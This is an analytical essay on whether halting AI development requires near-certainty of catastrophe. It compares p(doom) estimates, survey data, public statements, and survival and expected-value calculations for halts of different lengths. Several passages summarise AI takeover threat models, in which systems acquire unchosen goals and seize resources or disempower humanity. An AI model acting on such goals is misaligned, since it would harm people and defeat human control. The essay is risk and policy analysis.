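# Does a call to halt AI development require near-certainty of catastrophe?

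## The claim that only near-certainty justifies a halt

The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers, public figures and legislators want governments to stop them. They fear a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People on all sides estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, and it is easy to assume that a call to stop makes sense only if that probability is close to 100%.

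People who cite similar odds of catastrophe can respond to them very differently. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger works for a company that builds some of the most capable AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Sanders cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, whose estimate is 10–20%.

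### The terms

Researchers call such a number a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", meaning how likely a person thinks it is that AI will cause a catastrophe. A weather forecaster can check her 70% chances of rain against past weather, but nobody has a record of past superintelligences. Every p(doom) is therefore a degree of belief, not a measured frequency, as the Cosmos Institute explains in *Not Even Wrong*. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, put the danger at roughly one in three and called the figure intuitive, with no formal model behind it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026).

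People also give probabilities for different events. Turner counted extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation. The AI critic Gary Marcus takes the usual meaning to be extinction soon, say within a hundred years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which is vaguer than either. An estimate above 90% counts as near-certainty, and one between 10% and 50% counts as moderate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives about a 50% chance that "we all die", which is at the top of the moderate range.

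Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, dislikes the practice of giving a probability of doom, or p(doom). He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. In remarks titled *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he objects that two people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world, and that a useful number would depend on what people do. He would rather they told each other "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction.

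The policies at issue are mostly halts and slowdowns. A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable frontier AI or of superintelligence. It may have an end date, a condition for resuming, or neither. Under a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately limited pace. Turner wants to slow the largest training runs but let smaller laboratories and startups carry on. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, thinks that is too weak, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*. A halt can leave existing models in use. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wants a moratorium on training the most advanced models but would let people keep using the existing ones, according to Fakti's *AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

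### Three claims that pass for one

The idea that a halt is only for people who are sure of doom combines three claims. The necessity claim is that a halt is reasonable only for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe above 90%. The sufficiency claim is that a high estimate alone justifies a halt. The factual claim about advocates is that the people who call for a halt are nearly certain of catastrophe.

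Any of these could be true while the others were false. Suppose everyone who wants to drain an old dam is sure it will burst. Their certainty doesn't show that certainty is required, since a one-in-ten chance of bursting might be reason enough to drain it. Being sure would not by itself justify draining it, either. If draining the dam would flood another valley, or if nobody can make the owner do it, someone sure it will burst may do better to reinforce the wall. MIRI itself worked for years on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.

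Each claim needs its own test. The necessity claim can be tested with arithmetic. It fails if a halt is still the better choice for someone with a moderate estimate of the probability of catastrophe, given plausible figures for the risk that remains after a halt and the losses from waiting. The sufficiency claim depends on what a halt would achieve and whether anyone can bring one about. The claim about advocates can be tested only against what people who asked for a halt have said about their own estimates.

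A podcast conversation between Jon Bateman and Nate Soares, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), shows how easily the claims can be confused. Bateman, who hosts the programme for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Soares, MIRI's president, that the field agreed with about half of his argument. Many respected people, Bateman said, put the chance of a grievous assault on humanity anywhere from 10% to 50%, but only a minority thought that research had to stop. Soares answered that the disagreement was smaller than it looked, because many of those people think a stop is impossible, which is different from thinking it a bad idea. He offered this as an impression. If he is right, some moderates stay out of the campaign for a halt because they think it can't succeed, and their absence is not evidence that only near-certainty justifies a halt.

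### Near-certainty, and one chance in ten

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case that catastrophe is nearly certain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems by tuning vast sets of numbers against data, without understanding the result, so a system can end up with goals that nobody chose. Since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, a superintelligence with such a goal would take the resources people depend on, out of indifference rather than malice, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. Their prediction covers only superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding, but on that condition they are about as sure as anyone in the field. MIRI's *The Problem* reports that the institute's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without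 an aggressive policy response in the near term, and Yudkowsky once told a journalist 99.5%, in a profile that Currier reposted. They want an international treaty under which no state builds superintelligence or allows anyone on its territory to do so. It would leave chatbots, self-driving cars and narrow medical AI alone. Soares told Bateman that states should back the treaty with monitoring, then with sabotage of the kind that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and with military force as a last resort.

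MIRI's own technical governance team thinks the case for that treaty doesn't depend on the 90% figure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start with the book's prediction, then note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. They write that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They argue that governments already require strict safeguards, in the nuclear industry for example, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Soares similarly told Bateman that if a downtown bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing, nobody would weigh that against the benefits of keeping it open; the city would close it and build a better one.

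Scher and colleagues use this argument to support a severe agreement. Training runs above 10²² floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would forbid a repeat of that run. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10²³ operations. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the agreement opens some paths to authoritarian abuse.

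Judging a 10% risk unacceptable does not by itself justify a halt on this scale. A city can close a bridge because closing it removes the danger and people have another way across, but with AI both points are in dispute. Scher and colleagues partly address this by arguing that licensing and regulation would not reduce the risk enough, because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align an advanced AI, that is, to give it goals that match human values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people alive today also stand to lose from a delay. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a pause even at a baseline risk of "only" 5%. Whether 5%, 10% or 25% is too high depends on the alternative, which the bridge comparison leaves out.

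### What the public texts ask for

Many people have joined the call for a halt by signing a public text, which commits them only to what the text says. Three of these texts come up often.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A week later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, the institute explained that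 it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The proposed halt was short, but had no fixed condition for ending it.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a halt, a slowdown or any other specific measure, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were able to sign it while their companies continued training larger models. Citing the statement as support for a halt reads more into it than its signatories agreed to.

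The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026; this press release now carries a March 2026 date). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The proposal is still a halt in the sense defined above, since development would stop until the conditions were met.

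None of the three texts contains a probability. The 2023 letter refers to "profound risks to society and humanity". The paragraph of context that accompanies the superintelligence statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, mentions "even potential human extinction" at the end of a list that begins with economic obsolescence and the loss of freedoms. The two calls for a halt set a standard of proof that requires builders to show that the technology is safe, without requiring anyone to show that it is deadly. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% does not think safety is beyond reasonable doubt, and can sign both texts without contradiction. Even someone with a p(doom) near zero could endorse the condition of public buy-in on democratic grounds.

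That doesn't refute the claim that only near-certainty justifies a halt, because people can sign things without good reason. Whether a moderate estimate of the risk gives them good reason is a separate question.

### From an estimate to a recommendation

An estimate of the chance of catastrophe, whether 20% or 95%, is not enough by itself to decide whether to recommend halting AI development.

1. State the estimate: which event, by what date, and on what assumption about how governments and companies behave.
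2. Compare the risks. The risk if development continues as now has to stand against the risk that remains once development resumes after a halt, together with the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation in the meantime.
3. Count the cost of delay, and decide whether the interests of possible future people count alongside those of people alive now.
4. Set a tolerance, the highest chance of catastrophe that they would accept for a given benefit.
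5. Judge feasibility: whether a halt can be had, whether it would hold, and what to recommend if the answer is no.
6. Check the result against practice, that is, against what researchers with moderate and with near-certain estimates have in fact recommended.

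## Stating the estimate so that a recommendation can follow from it

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares three researchers' estimates of the danger from AI and notes that their assumptions differ. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction at over 10% in the next decade. Geoffrey Irving's estimate is about 50%, but he gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% for the next three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A reader can't tell from the percentages alone which researcher is most worried or has the best reason to want a halt.

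The event, the period and the assumption about policy each change what a number means.

### The event

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential. He has in mind partly misaligned AIs, a regime with abhorrent values that controls the AIs, and a nuclear war or engineered plague on the way to superintelligence.

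The "additional" 30% applies only if the first event does not happen, which has an 80% probability. The total is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, not the 50% you would get by adding 20 and 30. Alexander can truthfully answer 20% or 44%, depending on the question. He uses the 20% as his p(doom).

Neither figure is exactly the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. The 20% leaves out futures in which people survive under AIs that ignore their wishes. The 44% includes a war between rivals in the AI race, which some people would blame on the rivals rather than on AI. The 44% is probably more relevant to a decision about a halt, because a halt would postpone those dangers too.

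Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published several probability estimates in 2023 because people kept confusing one with another. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, meaning a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. Of that, 15 points were for systems that humans build and 7 for smarter systems that those systems build later. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. His broadest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years, which adds together the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other deaths, and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia.

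Christiano's p(doom) can be quoted as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which event is meant. By "most humans die" he meant that more than half do, which is not extinction. Half of his takeover probability covers outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years on. He also warned that his numbers have about "0.5 significant figures", so the gap between 20% and 22% means nothing, but the gap between 11% and 46% comes almost entirely from the choice of event. His view has since changed, and according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

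### The period

Even careful reporters can get an estimate's time period wrong. Hubinger wrote of extinction "within the next decade", and the body of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports it that way. But the summary at the top uses "this decade", which has only three or four years left. The two phrases may have been confused because Coxon had spoken of "the end of the decade".

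Estimating risk over a short period causes a worse problem when the question is whether to halt. Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction within ten years, and governments then stop development for fifteen years. Her ten-year estimate drops to nearly zero, however the time is used. If the laboratories then resume with no better methods, the halt has only postponed the danger. Alexander remarks that "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay", but a ten-year p(doom) does fall with delay, so any halt longer than ten years seems to remove the risk.

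The estimate therefore has to cover what happens after development resumes. It can have no end date, or it can run from a technical milestone. Christiano's ten-year period starts when somebody builds powerful AI, so a halt would delay it too. Alexander's 20% concerns the first AIs past the point of no return, whenever they come. An estimate with a calendar date still gives a minimum, since a person who expects a 10% risk in the next decade must expect at least 10% in total.

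### What governments and companies do

Two quantities matter for a halt. The risk without a halt, P0, is the probability of AI catastrophe if development continues as now. The risk after a halt, P1, is the probability that remains once development resumes. A p(doom) given with no policy attached is usually neither of these. The person has some view about whether governments will act, and that view is already in the number. If q is the chance she gives to a halt, her overall estimate P is a weighted average:

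P = q × P1 + (1 − q) × P0

Suppose her overall estimate is 20%, she thinks a halt has a 40% chance of happening, and she thinks it would leave a 10% risk. Then 0.20 = 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × P0, so P0, the risk without a halt, is 0.16 / 0.60, or about 27%. If she compares her 20% with the 10%, she will conclude that a halt reduces the risk by 10 points, when on her own beliefs it reduces it by about 17. She makes this error because her 20% already includes the chance of a halt. The error grows as she thinks a halt more likely. With an 80% chance of a halt and everything else the same, her 20% would imply a P0 of 60%.

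The formula also limits what people with very high estimates can believe about a halt. P0 cannot exceed 100%, so someone whose overall estimate is 95%, and who thinks a halt would cut the risk to 50%, can give a halt at most a 10% chance. An unconditional 95% therefore implies believing that a halt is very unlikely or would hardly help. MIRI's "upward of 90%" doesn't imply this, because it is a P0: it assumes no aggressive policy response. Someone could agree with MIRI, put P0 at 95%, expect a halt with 60% probability, and think the halt would leave a 5% risk. Her overall p(doom) would be about 41%, which would place her among the moderates if people were sorted by that number.

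Alexander put the risk at 20% before he thought a pause was realistic, and later came to put the chance of a good US–China agreement at about 40%. (By a good pause he mostly means limiting training to a slow, monitored rate, which is a slowdown.) He considered cutting his 20% to 12%, since 12% remains if 40% of the risk disappears. That calculation assumes that a pause removes the danger completely, so that P1 is zero. Alexander thinks a pause would help alignment a little and mostly delay the danger. He also thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that are safer anyway, since slow progress and frightening early accidents make both a pause and successful alignment more probable. He guesses that the true figure is a few points above 20% with no pause and a few points below it if a pause is possible, and he rounds both to 20%. He concedes that he may be too attached to the number.

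His point about safer worlds also shows how the formula can mislead. Suppose half of all possible worlds are hopeful, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and half are grim, with a 30% risk. Governments halt development in 60% of the hopeful worlds and 20% of the grim ones, and the halt changes nothing except the date. Catastrophe then follows in 15% of the worlds with a halt and about 23% of those without, so the halt appears to reduce the risk by 8 points when it doesn't reduce it at all. Someone who works backwards from an overall estimate can make this mistake, so it is better to ask her directly for P0, the probability of catastrophe if nobody stops development, and use the formula to check her answer.

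Forecasters already ask questions this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimates the spread of authoritarian government twice, once with no condition and once assuming rapid AI progress. The same method, with a halt as the condition, would produce P0 and P1 without any algebra.

The meaning of "as now" also depends on how much effort companies are assumed to put into safety. Alexander's 20% assumes their current effort. He would say 50% if they pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives push them. Christiano likewise gave 22% for takeover with realistic efforts to prevent it and perhaps 50% with no effort, though he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario. The lower figures should be compared with a halt, since development now includes current safety work.

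### What surveys of AI researchers measured

Surveys can have these difficulties too, since respondents may not all get the same question. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% (2,778 people) took part, and the team gave random subsets of them different versions of the question about extinction.

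One group of 1,321 estimated the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A second group, of 661, estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. A third group, of 655, answered the first group's question with "within the next 100 years" added. The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

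The second result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together, yet its median was twice as high. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted himself, but the narrower event should still have produced a lower number. Grace and colleagues treat effects of wording as a reason to doubt the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

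The gap between median and mean matters when people quote the survey. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. "Researchers think there is a 5% chance" and "nearly half of researchers think there is at least a 10% chance" are both fair descriptions of the same answers.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the main figures. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients responded. It analyzed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The answers were more than 18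 months old when they were published. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names.

Both surveys also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic. In 2023, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. A year later, 34% chose slower, 29% the current pace and 34% faster, and the share who wanted "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. So even if everyone who wanted to slow down had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, about a third of the people who gave such estimates did not want to slow down. Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a later survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping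 frontier development. That survey's question included stopping as an option and concerned only frontier AI, so the rise from about a third to more than half may partly reflect the different question.

The main weakness of the AI Impacts figures for a decision about a halt is that the survey question doesn't specify a policy. Each respondent could assume a halt, strict regulation or an unrestrained race, and the median mixes all of these assumptions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how hard this is to fix afterwards. The 2026 paper describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used the 2023 question reworded to include "unimpeded". The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The paper attributes the gap to several causes, including the self-selected audience, the added word, answers in bands instead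 of free numbers, and two more years of AI progress, so nobody can say how much of the gap the added word explains. Estimates also vary greatly with who answers. Attendees at a 2026 summit of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

Other surveys measure attitudes. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Despite the title, the survey did not ask for a probability of catastrophe. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, before and after reading a short text about AI. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent,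 since someone who puts the risk at 5% can be concerned about it and still think that estimates of 50% are too high. Field found that views clustered around two pictures of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent, and that people less familiar with safety concepts leaned towards the tool. This helps explain why estimates differ, but the responses can't be used to work out anyone's P0.

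### Comparing answers to different questions

Two people's probability estimates can be compared only if they answer the same question. Writing each one as a full sentence shows whether they do: "The probability that [event] happens by [date], if governments and companies do [action], is [number]." If either sentence has a blank that can't be filled, or the two differ in more than the number, the estimates can't be compared.

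Estimates that specify the event, period and policy can still describe very different outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have "catastrophic" outcomes between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. But "catastrophic" there includes a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, both far short of extinction.

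| Who | Estimate | Event | Period | Assumed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | extinction | next ten years | unspecified |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | unspecified | unspecified |
| Williams | 70% | extinction | next three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Alexander | 20% | first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | whenever such AIs arrive | current safety effort |
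| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | mostly within ten years of powerful AI | realistic efforts at prevention |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | 10% | extinction or similar disempowerment | unspecified | unspecified |
| 272 experts | over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | for example, a million deaths | 2025–2030 | business as usual |

One person could consistently give both Hubinger's and Williams's figures. If she thought there was an 85% chance of regulation that removed the danger, and a 70% chance of extinction otherwise, her overall estimate would be 0.15 × 0.70, or 10.5%. Hubinger and Williams probably do disagree, but we can't conclude that from their figures alone.

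Most of the gaps in the table lead to underestimates of P0. An extinction figure is a minimum for catastrophe, which also includes permanent loss of control. A ten-year figure is a minimum for the total risk. An overall figure is normally lower than P0 because it includes some chance that a halt or another policy will help. Hubinger's "over 10%" could be too low for all three reasons, so people who quote it as his estimate of the danger of carrying on are probably understating that danger.

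Suppose two people state their estimates in full, and one puts P0 at 20% and the other at 95%. Both mean a catastrophe caused by AI at any point in the future, and both assume that companies go on building more capable AI with about the present safety effort and that nobody enforces a halt. The lower figure is near Alexander's, and the higher is roughly what MIRI's leaders believe. The two people disagree about how dangerous it is to carry on, and neither has yet said how much danger a halt would remove.

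## Comparing the risk with a halt and without one

Lukas Gloor thinks people spend too long arguing about how high the risk from AI is, and not long enough asking whether a pause would lower it. When he wrote *AI pause can be the best course of action* in June 2024, he put the risk at 70%. But he argued that even if the risk were only 5%, a five-year pause "would clearly be good" if there were a robust argument that it would cut the risk to 4%. He held this view even after allowing for the people who would die during the pause from causes that AI might have prevented.

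Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4% prevents a catastrophe in one possible future in a hundred, and so does cutting the risk from 95% to 94%. If two pauses have the same downsides and each lowers the risk by one percentage point, they are equally worth having.

A commenter objected to the timing. The commenter imagined a huge campaign to stop the release of GPT-5 that fails, after which nothing terrible happens. The same thing happens with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and by the time a dangerous model arrives, nobody takes the idea of a pause seriously. The commenter thought 5% was far too high, but said that even at 5% it would be better to wait for "a significant chance of imminent danger". Gloor agreed that timing matters. Neither thought that a pause required a high p(doom). They were discussing what a pause would achieve at a given moment, which can't be determined from p(doom).

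Gloor's example does leave something out, which is everything else that could go wrong during the five years.

### The survival test

The longer the world goes without superintelligence, the longer it faces other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, some of which an aligned superintelligence might end. *Differential technological development* gives an early version of this argument, based on a survey of attendees at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. On a simple reading of their answers, getting advanced AI sooner could easily lower humanity's total risk of the most extreme catastrophes.

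Without a halt, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − P0, where P0 is the risk if development continues as now. With a halt, civilisation has to come through two dangers in turn. It has to last until development resumes, which has a probability of 1 − B, where the background risk B is the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation during the halt. Then it has to come through the arrival of superintelligence, which has a probability of 1 − P1, where P1 is the AI risk that remains after the halt. A halt raises the chance of survival when

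(1 − B) × (1 − P1) > 1 − P0

The formula includes background risk only for the years that the halt adds, because the dangerous years before superintelligence would otherwise arrive occur with or without a halt and cancel out. It also assumes that a superintelligence that goes well ends the other dangers. If it ended only half of them, the halt would add roughly half as much background risk, because the other half would threaten people with or without a halt.

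In the same Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander, who puts the AI risk at 20%, suggested some values for the background risk, which he called "fake numbers". For a 30-year pause, he put the chances that humanity destroys itself with bioweapons, with nuclear weapons, and through some kind of social decline at 5% each. The calculations below use his figures but are not his. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, which makes B about 14%.

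If P0 is 20%, 800 of 1,000 possible futures avoid catastrophe without a halt. With a 30-year halt, about 143 are lost to other causes before AI development resumes, which leaves 857. For the halt to do better, AI must cause catastrophe in fewer than 57 of those 857, so P1 has to be below about 6.7%, a reduction of two-thirds from P0.

With a P0 of 95%, only 50 futures in 1,000 avoid catastrophe without a halt. The 30-year halt again leaves 857 futures. If AI leads to catastrophe in 807 of those, 50 remain, the same number as without a halt. The halt therefore reduces the risk if P1 is below about 94.2%.

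Alexander's figures imply a background risk of about 0.51% a year, or 2.5% over a five-year halt. At that rate, the requirements are much easier to meet.

| Length of halt | Background risk (B) | P1 must be below, if P0 is 5% | P1 must be below, if P0 is 20% | P1 must be below, if P0 is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5% | 2.5% | 17.9% | 94.9% |
| 30 years | 14.3% | impossible | 6.7% | 94.2% |

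Gloor's example fails this test if the background risk is 0.5% a year. A five-year pause that leaves a 4% risk from AI then gives a 93.6% chance of survival, against 95% without the pause. The example passes if the background risk is below about 0.2% a year, but it doesn't include a background risk, so it doesn't establish whether the pause is clearly good.

If P0 is 5%, a 30-year halt can't lower the total risk, even if it makes AI perfectly safe, because the background risk over those years is larger than the AI risk it removes. In general, a halt can help only if P0 is larger than B. This is the only minimum the test sets for P0, and on Alexander's figures it is about 14% for a 30-year halt and 2.5% for a five-year one. A moderate estimate of 20% is above both.

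The result for the long halt depends heavily on the guess about background risk. If the true rate were 0.1% a year, a 30-year halt would only have to lower a 20% risk to about 17.6%, instead of 6.7%. The rate is also unlikely to be constant. Alexander expects the other dangers to grow over time. If he is right, the early years of a halt add less risk than the average year, and a five-year halt adds less than the table suggests.

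Alexander thinks that even a 30-year pause "probably comes out net positive". His 20% estimate alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the pause would have to remove two-thirds of the risk and he expects a pause to help alignment only a little. His reasons are that a pause might also make outcomes such as dictatorship less likely, and that it might not last 30 years. Pauses of about five years, he writes, "seem like no-brainers". If he used his broader 44% estimate, which includes permanent dictatorship, the 30-year pause would need to bring the total down to about 35%. That cut of nine points out of 44 is still large, but smaller than 13 out of 20.

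### What a high estimate adds

Suppose someone puts P0 at 95% and thinks that after a 30-year halt the laboratories would resume where they left off, having learned nothing. P1 is then also 95%, and the chance of survival falls from 5% to about 4.3%. On this test she should oppose the halt, although she is nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone else puts P0 at 20% and thinks that a five-year halt would bring the risk down to 10%. That halt raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 88%, so he should support it.

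A high estimate does help the case for a halt, in two ways. There is more risk to remove: a halt can take at most 20 points off a 20% risk, and up to 95 off a 95% risk. The bar is also lower. The cut that a halt has to achieve is

(1 − P0) × B / (1 − B)

which shrinks as P0 rises. Nuclear war during a halt is a loss only if the future would otherwise have gone well, and for someone at 95% that is true of one future in twenty. With the 30-year halt, she needs a cut of less than one point, and the person at 20% needs more than 13.

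So the person with the high estimate needs much less evidence that a halt works. She still needs some, and the beliefs that made her estimate high can make that evidence hard to accept. If she puts P0 at 95% because researchers have had too little time, she will expect a halt to help a great deal. But if her reason is that nobody can align a superintelligence, however long they work on it, she will expect P1 to be about 95% as well. In her view, a halt that ends only postpones the danger, which may still be worth something to the people who live through the halt but doesn't raise the chance that civilisation survives.

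### How long to wait

There is nothing special about five years or 30. Once a halt is in place, governments could ask every year whether to wait one more. Let s be the chance that superintelligence goes well if development resumes now, which is 1 − P1, and let b be the yearly background risk. After t years of waiting, the chance of survival is

e^(−bt) × s(t)

and calculus shows that this keeps rising as long as s grows by a larger proportion each year than b. In plain terms, it pays to wait while the chance of a safe launch is growing faster, in percentage terms, than other dangers are eating into the chance of getting there.

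With Alexander's 0.51% a year and a P0 of 20%, s starts at 80%, so a year of waiting has to add 0.51% of 80, or about 0.4 percentage points, to s. With a P0 of 95%, s starts at 5%, and less than 0.03 points is enough. Someone with a moderate estimate who believes that each year of a halt lowers the risk by half a point should therefore support a halt for now.

The rule also determines when to stop waiting. As the risk falls, the yearly improvement needed to justify waiting rises towards 0.51 points, while there is less risk left to remove. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk is just under 5%, whatever it was to start with. Someone who starts at 20% gets there in about 14 years, and the chance of survival rises from 80% to 89%. Someone who starts at 95% has to wait about 29 years, and the chance rises from 5% to 82%.

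If safety work removes only 2% of the remaining risk each year, the stopping point is about 20%. The moderate should then not halt at all, and the near-certain person should wait for more than 70 years. A halt is worthwhile to nearly everyone who thinks there is a danger if safety work progresses quickly, but only to people who think the danger is great if it progresses slowly. Nobody has measured how fast safety work would reduce the risk, so both rates are illustrations.

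### An expected-value calculation

Critics often say that PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for a halt, ignores the benefits of AI. One of its defenders responded with *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, which assumes that superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if the world delays it to 2100. A good outcome is worth $10²⁶, roughly the combined output of a trillion present-day Earths. A bad one costs $10¹⁸, for a trillion lost future lives at a million dollars each. The 66 years of delay cost $10²⁴ in deaths and suffering that AI could have prevented. On these numbers, superintelligence is worth about $5 × 10²⁵ in 2034 and about $7 × 10²⁵ in 2100, so the world should wait.

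The size of the sums matters very little here, because both options offer nearly the same payoff and 70% is more than 50%. The defender assumes the extra 20 points, on the premise that more time for safety research helps, and invites optimists to add 20 points to their own probability of success. But the argument is meant for anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more, and someone who puts it at 5% can gain at most five points.

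The calculation also omits background risk. At Alexander's rate, civilisation has about a 71% chance of lasting another 66 years. Multiplying that by 0.70 gives about 0.50, which eliminates the gain from waiting.

A commenter suggested that civilisation might collapse if it never gets beyond human intelligence. The defender replied that readers could give a negative value to the baseline, a future without superintelligence, and doubted that this would affect the conclusion. It wouldn't, but only because both options end in superintelligence, in 2034 or in 2100. A collapse along the way would matter a great deal, because the risk of it reduces the 70% for waiting. But if research could produce the same 20-point gain in 20 years, waiting would win by about 63% to 50%. The calculation makes a reasonable case for a halt that lasts as long as research is making good progress, but a poor one for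 a halt until 2100.

### Whether time lowers the risk

These calculations require a value for P1, which is harder to estimate than P0. Time alone doesn't make AI safe. If the danger depends only on how capable the AI is, and nothing else improves during the halt, then P1 equals P0 and the halt adds background risk without reducing the danger from AI.

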